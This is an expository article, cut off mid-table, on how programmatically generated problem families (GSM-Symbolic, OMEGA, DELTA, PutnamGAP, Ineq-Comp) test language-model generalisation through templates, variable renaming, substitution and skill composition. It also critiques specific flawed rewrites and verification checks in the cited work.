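# Generated problem families as tests of generalisation in language models

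## What is a generated problem family?

A generated problem family is a set of related problems that a computer program produces from a single template. The template consists of a text with slots for names, numbers or structures, along with rules for filling the slots and a way to compute the answer. Researchers use such families to study language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large bodies of text. A model that answers one question correctly may have learned how to solve questions of that kind, or its training text may have contained that question. A few hundred correct answers to questions that share a method and differ in known ways are much harder to explain by memory alone.

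The template below belongs to GSM-Symbolic, a collection of 100 templates for grade-school word problems. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print it in full. Slightly reworded, it runs:

> Each minute NAME peels N1 FOOD. A pan holds N2 FOOD and needs T minutes to sauté them. How many minutes does NAME need to peel and then sauté TOTAL FOOD?

Three of its instances:

| NAME | FOOD | N1 | N2 | T | TOTAL | Answer in minutes |
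|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | shrimps | 6 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 |
| Claire | onions | 6 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 |
| Sarah | clams | 8 | 40 | 12 | 200 | 200/8 + (200/40) × 12 = 85 |

The words outside the slots never change, and neither does the calculation. The program divides TOTAL by N1 to get the peeling time, divides TOTAL by N2 to get the number of pans, multiplies the pans by T and adds the two times. Claire's onions are a surface variant of Sophia's shrimps: new words, same mathematics, same answer. Sarah's clams bring new numbers and a new answer, but the same steps still solve the problem, which makes it a plan-preserving variant. (There are subtler ways to rewrite a problem, and the next section describes them.)

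Under the filling rules, N1 runs from 4 to 15, N2 from 20 to 50 in steps of five, T from 5 to 20, and TOTAL from 60 to 200 in steps of ten. TOTAL must also be a multiple of both N1 and N2, so that the peeling time in minutes and the number of pans are whole numbers. A total of 110 can never occur, for example, because no permitted pan size divides it evenly. The rules allow 2,096 combinations of numbers, not counting the choices of name and food.

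### Templates, parameters and complexity

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, give the idea a compact notation. OMEGA is a benchmark of 40 problem generators in six areas of mathematics, from arithmetic to logic puzzles. Write τ for a template and θ for one way of filling its slots. The permitted fillings form a set Θ(τ), and x(τ,θ) is the finished problem that comes from filling τ with θ. The family is the set of all such problems:

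P(τ) = { x(τ,θ) : θ ∈ Θ(τ) }

A complexity measure δ then assigns a positive whole number δ(θ) to every filling, which lets the researcher rank instances from simple to complex.

In the kitchen problem, τ is the text with its six slots, and θ is a list of values such as (Sophia, shrimps, 6, 30, 10, 90). Θ(τ) contains only the lists that meet the divisibility conditions, and x(τ,θ) is the finished question about Sophia and the shrimps. The template does not define δ. If we count arithmetic operations, as OMEGA does for its mixed-arithmetic problems, every instance has δ = 4, because each requires two divisions, a multiplication and an addition.

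OMEGA's templates can produce harder problems as δ increases. In one template, δ is the size of a grid, and the solver counts the paths from the bottom left to the top right that move only right or up and avoid blocked cells. The 4 × 4 grid that Sun and colleagues print has four blocked cells and exactly one path, which a reader can find by hand. A 10 × 10 grid with no blocked cells has 48,620 paths, too many to trace one by one, so the solver needs a method, such as working through the grid cell by cell and giving each cell the sum of the counts to its left and below it.

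Researchers differ on how alike the members of a family must be. Mondorf and colleagues want every instance to share the same chain of reasoning, and they found that some existing templates don't meet this requirement. In EngTrace, a collection of engineering problems, some templates contained a slot that changed the question itself. With one value, the solver had to find the greatest load a rod could bear for a permitted stretch, and with the other, the stretch for a given load. Mondorf and colleagues split such templates in two. Sun and colleagues instead want parameters that change the course of the solution within one strategy, and they criticise earlier benchmarks for changing the numbers but not the solution path. This reference counts both kinds of set as families, since the problems in each are meant to call on one skill, but a failure means something different in each. If a model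 solves Sophia's problem and fails Sarah's, it has failed on a problem that requires the same four operations. A model that solves the small grid and fails the large one may know the method but make a mistake somewhere in a long series of additions.

### Why generate problems when so many exist?

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose questions researchers often give to language models, has 30 new questions a year. Once those questions are online, they or close copies of them can end up in the next model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. A score on a contaminated test reflects both skill and recall, in unknown proportions. A generator can produce as many new instances as an experiment needs after a model's training has ended.

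However, new instances still share the same template, a limitation that people who design tests for humans have known about for a while. The review *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025) reports that people who take the same cognitive ability test twice improve with a mean effect size of 0.37 to 0.42, compared with 0.22 to 0.23 for those who get an alternate version the second time. But when the alternate version differs only in surface features, the gain is often almost as large as with the identical test. The review also treats every question from a leaked template as compromised.

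Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003), in *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing*, print a question from a template for the GRE, the American admission test for graduate schools. The examinee is given the scale of a map and must say which is greater, the distance on the map between two cities or a stated length. The program varies the scale, the units and the distance. It computes the stated length by rounding down the true map distance, so the map distance is greater in every instance the template can produce. An examinee who had been told to pick the first option on map questions would get all of them right without doing any division.

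Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this difficulty in *RL Grokking Recipe* by inventing the material. Their benchmark, DELTA, consists of families of programming problems, including a group adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots. They devised a new programming syntax for the game and wrote new puzzles, so that neither could have appeared in any model's training data. This is a stronger safeguard than changing the numbers in an existing problem, but each family takes much more work to create.

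The program that fills the slots also computes the answer, by formula, by exhaustive enumeration or, for some of OMEGA's geometry problems, by drawing the figure and counting its polygons with image-recognition software. Sun and colleagues describe such answers as correct by construction, which is true as long as the code and the wording are right. A mistake in either spreads to every instance. The OMEGA paper's opening illustration has a small mistake of this kind in its wording, where a question about rectangles in an octagon ends by referring to the diagonals of "the dodecagon". A less obvious drawback is that if a short program can answer a problem, a model with access to tools can answer it by writing that program. This is one reason DELTA requires programs as answers.

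Experimenters seem to value generated problem families most for the control they give. Large open collections of mathematics and coding problems mix topics and difficulty levels. If a model trains on such a mixture and its score rises, it is hard to tell which skill improved, or whether the model learned to do anything new. With a generator, the researcher can hold the template fixed, enlarge the grid by one row and measure the effect. The researcher can also draw training and test problems from the same source and decide exactly how they differ.

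### Radicals and incidentals

Educational testers worked out much of this decades before language models existed. They call a single test question an item. Hively, Patterson and Page (1968), in *A "Universe-Defined" System of Arithmetic Achievement Tests*, defined sets of arithmetic problems through "item forms", which combine fixed text, variable elements and rules for replacing them. Sidney Irvine recalls in the opening chapter of *Item Generation for Test Development* (edited by Irvine and Kyllonen, 2002) that several laboratories began to build tests by algorithm from about 1985, mostly independently. One aim was to give every applicant a new test. Irvine, Dann and Anderson (1990), in *Towards a theory of algorithm-determined cognitive test construction*, gave British Army recruits four parallel forms of each generated test and found the forms statistically equivalent. Bejar (1991), in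 *A Generative Approach to Psychological and Educational Measurement*, described the ideal as a "grammar" that could generate every item in a domain and assign each one its statistical properties.

This work produced a distinction that is useful far beyond school tests. Irvine called the features that change an item's difficulty "radicals", and the surface features that should not change it "incidentals". Gierl, Zhou and Alves (2008) give an example in *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering*. Ann has paid $1,525 for a square lawn at $45 per square metre, and the pupil must find the length of its side. The lawn measures about 33.9 square metres, so the side is about 5.8 metres. The price is an incidental, because the pupil still divides and takes a square root if it changes. The lawn's shape is a radical. If the lawn is circular and the question asks for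 its radius, the pupil must also know the formula for the area of a circle and divide by π before taking the root, which gives about 3.3 metres.

An incidental is a feature that should leave difficulty unchanged, but this is a prediction, which testers check by giving the items to people. The results are mostly encouraging. Bejar and colleagues turned 147 GRE questions into templates and gave 243 students a test of 28 questions, at least half of which the computer generated on the spot. The scores correlated at 0.87 with the students' earlier GRE scores, about as well as two sittings of the real test correlate with each other. A separate test had three forms built from different instances of the same templates, and the difficulties correlated at between 0.80 and 0.88 from form to form. The results for some other families are worse. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*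 cites cases in which siblings from one template varied too much in difficulty to stand in for one another. Intuition is evidently a poor guide to what is incidental, since the same paper reports that experts' predictions of difficulty correlate with the measured values at anything from 0.10 or less up to 0.80.

The prediction has to be tested again for language models, because a feature that is incidental for a student may not be incidental for a model. Mondorf and colleagues found that a model can solve a template with some fillings and fail with others, although the reasoning is the same throughout. There are at least two possible explanations. The model may have memorised something close to the fillings it gets right, or the slot may be a radical for that model, as when larger numbers make its arithmetic less reliable. Much of the dispute over generated families is about which explanation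 fits a given case.

In 2019, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied generated problems to neural networks on a large scale with its Mathematics Dataset. The dataset covered a broad range of elementary topics, such as converting numbers from one base to another. It suited the models of its day but is now mainly of historical interest.

### The vocabulary of training and testing

A test is in-distribution when its problems come from the same generator settings as the training problems, and out-of-distribution when they come from settings that the researcher kept out of training. In the grid family, if a model trains on grids of up to 5 × 5, new 5 × 5 grids are an in-distribution test and 8 × 8 grids are an out-of-distribution test. Sun and colleagues study three types of generalisation: to harder instances, to combinations of skills, and to problems that need a new method. For each type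 in each area, they prepare training problems, in-distribution test problems and out-of-distribution test problems. The DELTA paper also uses "out-of-distribution" more broadly, for material such as Manufactoria that is probably unlike anything in a model's earlier training data. This broader claim is harder to establish for a released model, because outsiders rarely know what was in its training data.

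Fine-tuning means training a trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples include worked solutions, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar solutions.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no worked solutions. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a program called a verifier marks them, and training makes the better-marked attempts more likely. Generated families suit this method because the generator can supply the answer to each problem or tests for it. In Sun and colleagues' standard set-up for DELTA, each training step uses 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test case and 0 otherwise. Their training method learns from differences between attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from a problem when all 16 attempts fail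 or all 16 succeed.

Because models pick their words partly at random, repeated attempts at one problem can end differently. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.02, this gives 2% at k = 1, about 18% at k = 10 and about 92% at k = 128. The model and problem are the same in each case, so a pass@k figure means little without the value of k.

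In practice p is unknown, so pass@k is usually estimated from n attempts, of which c are correct. The estimate is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that include at least one correct attempt. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, there are 120 selections. Of these, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 64/120, or about 53%.

Sun and colleagues use k = 128 and take a pass@128 of zero to mean that the model fails even after many attempts. For a single problem, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average will still fail all 128 about 53% of the time. A family gives much stronger evidence. If the model had the same success rate on each of 100 problems from one family, the chance of it failing all 12,800 attempts would be less than one in a billion billion.

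## How can a problem be rewritten so that it still tests the same skill?

A rewritten version of a seed problem (an existing problem with a known answer) should look different enough that a model can't answer it from memory, but it should still test the same skill. The mildest rewrites change only the names of the variables, so the old proof still works line by line. The strongest rewrites change the setting, the numbers and the answer, so it takes work to establish that they still test the same skill.

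### Renaming the variables

For all real numbers a and b,

a² + b² ≥ 2ab

The proof that a² + b² ≥ 2ab starts from (a − b)² ≥ 0, which holds because a square is never negative. Expanding gives a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0, and adding 2ab to both sides gives the inequality. Renaming a to x and b to y changes the inequality to x² + y² ≥ 2xy, and the same renaming turns every line of the old proof into a line of a valid new one. The only condition is that different variables keep different names, because renaming both to x would give 2x² ≥ 2x², which needs no proof.

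Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, rename on a large scale. Their collection, PutnamGAP, starts from all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. For each variable and each fixed quantity in a problem, OpenAI's model o3 proposes a new name, and a program rejects the name if the problem already contains it. Constants such as π stay as they are. Every problem gets four renamed versions, each with a different kind of name. These are the names for a 1938 problem about the shape of a buoy:

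| Kind of name | Radius r | Height h | Volume V | Surface area S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | radius | altitude | volume | surfacearea |
| Unrelated words | monument | daybreak | calendar | landscape |
| Misleading | perimeterlength | depthvalue | surfacearea | corevolume |
| Random letters | qzxwvtnp | yrklsfhd | mnbvcxza | asdfghjk |

All four versions have the same answer, proof and plan. The names still aren't quite incidental, because most people would also read a formula more slowly if the variable for volume were called "surfacearea".

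The buoy problem, though, is posed entirely in words, and the symbols r, h, V and S first appear in the solution. The question is therefore identical in all four renamed versions, and only the reference solution changes. Any difference in a model's score on this problem between versions must come from chance or the grading.

Renaming variables can also corrupt the surrounding text. When Hao and colleagues renamed the variables in a model's own solution to a 1989 problem, "coefalpha" replaced both the variable a and the article "a", so the text began "coefalpha randomly chosen point".

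### Resampling names and numbers

The template with Sophia's shrimps comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which builds its templates from questions in GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. For each question, an annotator marks the names and numbers that may vary and writes rules for filling them in, including conditions such as divisibility. The steps to the solution stay the same in each new version, but the answer usually changes.

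A program then checks that none of the original values remain in the fixed text, that those values meet the conditions, and that the template's formula gives the original answer for them. This last check is useful but weak, because a wrong formula can still give the right answer for one set of values. For Sophia's 90 shrimps, the correct formula adds 15 minutes of peeling to 30 minutes of sautéing and gives 45. A wrong formula that multiplied the 15 minutes by the 3 pans would also give 45. The mistake would show with Sarah's clams, where the correct formula gives 85 and the wrong one gives 125. To catch such errors, Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten random instances of every template. After testing their models, they also review any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

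The arithmetic in a rewritten problem may still be harder or easier than in the original. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept their number ranges close to those in GSM8K and report that models still calculate accurately across the wider ranges. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) treats whether larger numbers make problems harder as an open question. It uses a statistical analysis to separate the effect of larger numbers from the effect of replacing the original problem with a variant, because a plain comparison of scores cannot distinguish the two.

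### Changing the story, and working backwards from a query

In competitive programming, contestants write programs that must give the right output for every input in a test suite, within a time limit. DELTA has five families of such problems, each centred on one algorithm. Sun and colleagues start with three to five published problems per family and expand them to about 500.

A language model first puts each seed problem into a standard form. It then writes brute-force solutions, which try every possibility, and programs that generate test cases. Next, an expert with at least eight years of competitive programming experience drafts ways to change the problem while keeping its main solution the same, and the model expands these drafts into detailed instructions. The model follows the instructions to write altered problems, each with its own brute-force solution and test generator. Brute-force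 solutions are simple enough to trust on small inputs, so their output can serve as the answer key. The team also adds large tests and adjusts their limits by hand so that an efficient Python program can finish in time but a brute-force one can't. Finally, the model retells each altered problem in up to 20 settings, including campus life, ancient warfare and an energy grid.

One seed problem describes a network in which each link is active for a single stretch of time. The program must determine, for every moment, whether the points can be split into two groups with no active link inside either group. In one altered version, each link is active for two separate stretches. The usual solution stores each stretch in a tree that covers the whole timeline, and it can store two stretches per link as easily as one.

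A retelling keeps the input format, the output format and the correct output for every input, so a program that solves one retelling solves them all. The alteration changes the correct outputs, and it tests the same algorithm only if the expert was right that the altered problem still needs it.

DELTA builds its families in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, in the opposite direction, from query to question. The researchers tell a language model which SQL feature to use, and the model drafts a question and a query for a fixed database. A program runs the query, and the resulting table supplies the tests. The model then writes the final question from the query, which is already known to work and has a known result. The seven families cover features such as joins, subqueries and changes to the data. Two problems in the same family share a SQL feature but may have little else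 in common, so this guarantee is close to "same topic".

### Substitution

Substituting √a for a and √b for b in the first inequality gives

a + b ≥ 2√(ab)

Unlike renaming, this step requires a and b to be non-negative, because negative numbers have no real square roots. Without this condition, a = b = −1 would give the false statement −2 ≥ 2. When a and b are non-negative, no new proof is necessary. For example, the new inequality with a = 4 and b = 9 gives 13 ≥ 12, which is what the old one gives for 2 and 3. Halving both sides of the new inequality shows that the average of two non-negative numbers is at least the square root of their product, which is the two-variable case of the famous inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM).

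Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, use this method on 75 seed inequalities, all at or below the level of an introductory olympiad problem. Each seed comes with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Of the 75, 25 call for AM-GM, 25 for the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the rest for other standard techniques. Each seed yields one variant that joins two copies of it (Type I) and one that substitutes into it (Type II). The general rule for Type II is:

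Seed: if X is in C, then f(X) ≥ g(X).

Variant: if T(X) is in C, then f(T(X)) ≥ g(T(X)).

X is the list of variables, C is the set of values that meet the seed's conditions, and T is the substitution. In our example, X = (a, b), f(X) = a² + b², g(X) = 2ab and T(X) = (√a, √b). C contains every pair of real numbers, but T is defined only for non-negative ones, so the variant needs the extra condition. If the seed is true, the variant must be true too, because it only applies the seed to particular values. Someone who spots the substitution can therefore prove the variant just by citing the seed.

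To generate variants automatically, Zhao and colleagues require every variable to be positive. Their program can then replace one variable or all of them by the square root, the square, the cube, the reciprocal, eˣ − 1 or log(1 + x). Each of these functions maps the positive numbers one-to-one onto the positive numbers, so any condition that could be met before the substitution can still be met after it. Using eˣ without the "− 1" would not guarantee this, because eˣ is always greater than 1 for positive x. For example, a seed problem that required a + b + c = 1 would become one that required eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ = 1, which no positive numbers satisfy.

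Some attractive substitutions fail this test, such as replacing a, b and c with a/b, b/c and c/a. For positive numbers, these three fractions always add up to at least 3, so the condition a + b + c = 1 would again become impossible to satisfy. Zhao and colleagues allow such substitutions only when the seed has no condition beyond positivity. This matters because a theorem with impossible conditions is vacuously true, so a model could prove it by showing that the conditions contradict each other, without working on the inequality.

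DELTA's Lean families use seeds from several published collections, including Ineq-Comp, and cover algebra, number theory, inequalities and geometry. Sun and colleagues rename variables and make small algebraic changes, such as reordering terms, adding the same quantity to both sides or multiplying both sides by a positive constant (a negative one would reverse the inequality). They also apply increasing functions to both sides. Taking logarithms requires both sides to be positive. Squaring requires both to be non-negative, since squaring both sides of the true inequality 1 ≥ −2 gives 1 ≥ 4, which is false. The program checks these conditions or adds them to the theorem as hypotheses.

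The program has to find the inequality in the Lean text before it can change both sides. If unusual formatting prevents this, the program leaves the problem unchanged. This introduces no errors, but some "variants" may be exact copies of their seeds. If one copy then landed in the training set and the other in the test set, the test would measure memory.

### A new setting with the same plan

PutnamGAP also contains one plan-preserving variant of each problem, which Hao and colleagues call a kernel variant. The model o3 writes it in five stages. They illustrate the stages with AM-GM, and the steps can be filled in as follows:

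1. The model turns the official solution into a graph in which each node is a claim and each arrow leads to a claim that follows from it. For AM-GM, the claims are (√a − √b)² ≥ 0, then a − 2√(ab) + b ≥ 0, then a + b ≥ 2√(ab).
2. It replaces each claim with a label for the method: "square always ≥ 0", "flatten square", "move terms".
3. It swaps one of the objects at the start of the proof for a new one, within limits set by the problem's own inequalities. Here b becomes b + c.
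4. It works through the graph and repeats each labelled step with the new object. This gives (√a − √(b + c))² ≥ 0, then a − 2√(ab + ac) + b + c ≥ 0, then a + b + c ≥ 2√(ab + ac).
5. It writes a question that has the last claim as its answer.

This rewrite requires a and b + c to be non-negative. It is just another substitution, and many of the other rewrites change the problem much more.

Five separate runs of o3 then act as judges. Each receives the original problem and solution, the labels, and the new problem and proof, and must check that every new step matches its label, that the proof is valid, and that the question makes sense and has a single answer. If any judge rejects the candidate, o3 patches it and the judges check it again. A candidate passes once all five judges approve it in two consecutive rounds, within a limit of 15 rounds. All 1,051 candidates passed, 987 without repair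 and 64 after it.

The judges' instructions don't ask whether the new problem is about as hard as the old one. The buoy problem is a good test of whether this matters. The original buoy is a cylinder of radius r and height h with a cone of height h on each end. For a fixed surface area S, the solver must find the shape with the greatest volume V:

S = 2πrh + 2πr√(r² + h²) and V = (5/3)πr²h

The rewritten version has only one cone, half as tall as the cylinder, and the flat bottom counts towards the area:

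S = 2πrh + πr² + πr√(r² + h²/4) and V = (7/6)πr²h

Both solutions follow the same five steps: write down S and V, use S to eliminate h, differentiate V and set the result to zero, check the endpoints, and convert the answer into the ratio h/r.

To eliminate h, the solver moves everything except the square root to one side and squares. In the original, both sides then contain the term 4π²r²h², which cancels and leaves a simple formula:

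h = (S² − 4π²r⁴)/(4πrS)

The rest takes a few lines, and the best ratio is 2/√5, or about 0.894. In the rewritten version, one side has 4π²r²h² and the other only a sixteenth of that. The h² terms survive, and the solver has to deal with a quadratic equation before differentiating anything. At the end, with k = h/r, there is a cubic:

15k³ − 32k² + 96k − 128 = 0

The equation has one positive root, about 1.552, and the question asks for a numerical approximation. The plan is the same for both problems, but the second is clearly harder, because eliminating h takes one line of algebra in the first and is the main obstacle in the second. The height of the cone is therefore what testers call a radical, although it looks like an incidental.

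The buoy problem is one of many that seem harder after rewriting. Hao and colleagues gave all 1,051 pairs to another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without telling it which problem was the original. It rated the two problems equally hard in 537 pairs, the rewrite harder in 487 and the rewrite easier in 27. One model's rating is weak evidence about any single pair, but the model rated the rewrite harder about 18 times as often as easier, and the two ratings should be about equally common if rewriting doesn't systematically change difficulty.

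Yeo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) also change the plan in *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations*. They want training problems that a small model still gets wrong, so they make the seeds harder. A language model translates a word problem into code for SymPy, an algebra library, and edits the code to add fractions, variables or extra steps. SymPy solves the new equations, and the language model turns them back into a word problem, often with a different story. The new problem may share little more than a topic with its seed. Yeo and colleagues also tried SMT-LIB, a format that states a problem as a list of constraints, but the resulting word problems often sounded unnatural.

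### Which errors does each check miss?

All of these methods need some way to catch bad variants. The checks differ in what they can establish:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by construction | The rule turns a sound seed into a sound variant | The seed, or the program that applies the rule |
| Solver | The answer fits the equations | The wording of the question |
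| Execution | The output is right on the data used | The meaning of the question on other data |
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | The statement itself, for example through impossible conditions |
| Model judges | Several model runs found no fault | Anything that all the runs overlook |
| Human audit | The sampled problems look sound to the reviewers | The problems outside the sample |

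A solver uses only the equations, not the wording of the question. Suppose the code contains x = 3(y − 2) and the language model writes "x is 2 less than three times y", which means x = 3y − 2. SymPy will solve the equation in the code correctly, but its answer will be wrong for the question as written.

Execution has a similar weakness. If a query selects customers who spent more than $100 and the question asks for those who spent at least $100, the tests won't reveal the error unless a customer in the database spent exactly $100. Comparison with a brute-force solution can fail because the same model may write both the problem and the brute-force program, and may misunderstand the problem in the same way both times.

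Hao and colleagues estimate that a flawed rewrite has less than a one in ten billion chance of passing their panel of judges. They assume that a single judge wrongly accepts a flawed candidate 4% of the time. Passing requires unanimous approval in two consecutive rounds, or ten such errors, so they raise 0.04 to the tenth power and multiply by 14, the number of pairs of consecutive rounds. This estimate is poorly supported. The 4% comes from an audit of 25 rejected candidates that found one wrong decision. That error was the rejection of a sound problem, which is little evidence of how often judges accept flawed ones. The calculation also treats the ten verdicts as independent, but they all come from the same model with the same instructions, so if one judge misses an error, the others probably will too.

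One of the rewrites that Hao and colleagues print as a case study is in fact false. The original, from 1939, defines three series:

u = 1 + x³/3! + x⁶/6! + …

v = x + x⁴/4! + x⁷/7! + …

w = x²/2! + x⁵/5! + x⁸/8! + …

The task is to prove that u³ + v³ + w³ − 3uvw = 1. The neat solution uses the derivatives u′ = w, v′ = u and w′ = v. With these, all the terms in the derivative of the left-hand side cancel, so the left-hand side is constant, and at x = 0 it equals 1.

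The rewrite changes the first term of u from 1 to 2, which gives a new series U = u + 1, and the task is to prove that U³ + v³ + w³ − 3Uvw = 8. This is true at x = 0, but the derivative of v is still u, not U, so the terms no longer cancel. At x = 2 the expression is about 8.53, so the statement as printed is false and cannot be proved. Hao and colleagues present the case as one where o3 solved the original and failed the rewrite.

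Another of their case studies, a 1938 problem, has a different flaw. The original lets contestants choose between an identity about determinants and a question about quadratic polynomials, and o3 chose the polynomials when it solved the original. The rewrite offers only determinants, so for o3 the two versions test different skills.

These examples probably overstate how common such flaws are, because Hao and colleagues chose them from problems that o3 solved in their original form but missed when rewritten, and faulty rewrites are concentrated in that group. For the same reason, even a few faulty rewrites could account for a noticeable share of a model's apparent failures. The team also checked 10% of the accepted rewrites by hand and found no substantive errors. This is somewhat reassuring, but even if nearly 3% of the whole collection, or about 30 problems, were faulty, a sample of about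 105 would contain no faulty ones one time in 20.

A variant can also be correct but no longer require the skill it is supposed to test. For example, a model can prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) without citing the AM-GM inequality, because a + b − 2√(ab) equals (√a − √b)², and squares are never negative. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the models they tested work this way, giving facts about squares to an automated Lean command for inequalities. Only one model applied the classical inequalities directly. Lean accepts both kinds of proof because both are correct. That is fine if the family is meant to test whether a model can prove inequalities, but a correct proof doesn't necessarily show that the model can use AM-GM.

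DELTA seems to contain a clearer case in its problem family for an algorithm called square root decomposition. The seed problem gives a long list of numbers. Each query gives a divisor p and a remainder x, and the program must return the sum of the numbers whose positions leave remainder x when divided by p. Other commands change single numbers in the list. With 10,000 numbers, the algorithm stores the totals for every divisor up to 100. For larger divisors, at most 100 positions share a remainder, so the program can add up their numbers when it receives the query.

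In the altered version, a polynomial assigns each position to a group, and the retelling turns positions into students and groups into clubs. Each query returns a club's total score, and each update changes one student's score. Nothing in the wording that Sun and colleagues print suggests that students ever change clubs. If they don't, a program can keep a running total for each club and adjust it whenever a score changes, without square root decomposition. This program would give the same answers as the brute-force solution and run fast enough to pass the large tests. The team had thought of brute force and set the limits on those tests to exclude it. They could have caught the running-total shortcut in the same way, by writing the program and checking whether it passes, but only if someone had thought of it first.

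## How are skills combined, and how are training and test problems separated?

A model that has two skills separately may still fail a problem that needs both. To test this, an experimenter can train the model on problems that use each skill alone, then test it on problems that combine two or more of them. Combining the skills and keeping the test problems distinct from the training problems are both easy to get wrong, because some combinations turn true statements into false ones, and a test problem that looks new may be solvable with a method the model has already practised.

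### Four ways to combine problems

The simplest way to combine skills is to place two problems side by side and ask for both answers, or for a single statement that joins them. Neither problem affects the other, so the solver mainly has to notice that there are two.

Skills can be combined more tightly by feeding the answer to one problem into the next. *Composition-RL* (2026) builds training problems in which the solver must find a value in the first problem before it can solve the second. *Select and Improve* (2026) chains up to five small problems in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can still add, subtract, multiply and divide. One example is arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after division by 7. In a two-part chain modulo 7, the solver might first compute 3x + 1 at x = 4, which gives 6, and then find the y for which 2y + 5 equals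 6. The answer is y = 4.

Longer chains are harder even for a solver that has no trouble combining steps. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, it will complete a five-step chain about 59% of the time. A model's score on chains is therefore evidence of trouble combining steps only if it is lower than the score calculated this way from its accuracy on single steps.

To evaluate a nested function f(g(x)) at a single number, a solver can work out g first and pass the result to f. The solver can't pass on a single number in this way in several of the families that Sun and colleagues built for OMEGA, because the problems concern a whole function, such as how many peaks its graph has. The order of nesting also matters. The graph of cos(π|x|) has a peak at every even whole number, while the graph of |cos(πx)| has one at every whole number, although both combine a cosine with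 an absolute value.

In DELTA's bouncing-ball problems, the model must write a program that simulates an object bouncing inside a polygonal container and gives the object's position at a stated time. Sun and colleagues take the correct positions from an existing physics engine. In one family the container rotates, in another the object rotates, and in the combined family both do. For the combined family, the program must simulate the two motions at the same time, because together they determine where and how each collision happens.

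Problems that combine skills usually take more steps, so composition is easily confused with length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates the two using Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. From 2, 3, 4 and 6, one can make (2 + 3) × (4 + 6) = 50 and 2 + (3 × (6 − 4)) = 8. Both take three operations, but the first joins two independent halves, while the second nests the operations one inside another. By recording the shapes of solutions, Park and colleagues can check whether a model succeeds with new shapes as well as with more numbers. The same problem can have solutions of different shapes, however, since 2 × 3 + 6 − 4 also equals 8.

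### Keeping a combined inequality true

Ineq-Comp's Type I variants place two copies of a seed inequality side by side, the second with new variable names. The obvious way to join them is to multiply, but this can fail. The inequality x² ≥ 2x − 1 is true for every x, because it rearranges to (x − 1)² ≥ 0. Multiplying it by its copy in y gives

x²y² ≥ (2x − 1)(2y − 1)

At x = y = −1, the left side is 1 and the right side is (−3) × (−3) = 9, so the new statement is false. Adding the two copies gives x² + y² ≥ 2x + 2y − 2, which is always true.

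Zhao and colleagues therefore multiply only when the smaller side, g, can't be negative, and otherwise add. With g ≥ 0, the larger side f can't be negative either, and the product follows in two steps:

f(X)·f(Y) ≥ g(X)·f(Y) ≥ g(X)·g(Y)

The first step multiplies f(X) ≥ g(X) by f(Y), and the second multiplies f(Y) ≥ g(Y) by g(X). Both multipliers are non-negative, so neither step reverses the inequality.

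The two halves of a Type I variant are identical apart from the names, so a solver who has proved one can reuse the proof for the other. The baseline for chains doesn't apply here, and Zhao and colleagues reasonably expect someone who can prove the seed to manage the variant with little extra work. It is less clear that a proof of the variant shows composition. For positive numbers, the seed a² + b² ≥ 2ab leads to

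(a² + b²)(c² + d²) ≥ 4abcd

One can prove this inequality by splitting it into its two halves, or by moving everything to the left, which gives (ac − bd)² + (ad − bc)², a sum that is never negative. The second proof doesn't use the seed, and most of the provers in the study use this kind of proof more often.

Ineq-Mix, the automatic part of Ineq-Comp, extends this method with three classes of transformation. The first joins two different inequalities, f₁ ≥ g₁ and f₂ ≥ g₂, for example by adding them with positive weights or by taking the maximum or the minimum on each side. If both g₁ and g₂ are positive, the program may also multiply the inequalities, divide them or combine their reciprocals. It divides them as f₁/g₂ ≥ g₁/f₂, because dividing left side by left side and right side by right side can give a false result. For example, 5 ≥ 4 and 3 ≥ 2 would give 5/3 ≥ 2, whereas the program's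 form gives 5/2 ≥ 4/3.

The second class replaces variables with other expressions, as in the Type II substitutions described earlier. The third class applies an increasing function to both sides, as in DELTA's Lean families. Some of these functions require a positive right-hand side, so the program records which problems have one. Applying any of the joining rules to two such problems produces another problem with a positive right-hand side, so the program can keep combining its own output.

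Joining two problems can also make their conditions impossible to meet. If one problem assumes a + b = 1 and the other a + b = 2, no numbers satisfy both, and the combined theorem is vacuously true. Ineq-Mix avoids this by joining two problems only if they have no variables in common or if at least one of them assumes nothing beyond positive variables. Of the 75 seeds, 65 fit the required format after small changes. The paper's 100 test problems use only the first class, so they test joining different inequalities but not the longer mixtures that the program can produce.

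### OMEGA's three splits

The OMEGA paper takes its three types of generalisation from Margaret Boden, who studied creativity in cognitive science. Each type has its own way of separating training from test problems:

| Type | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
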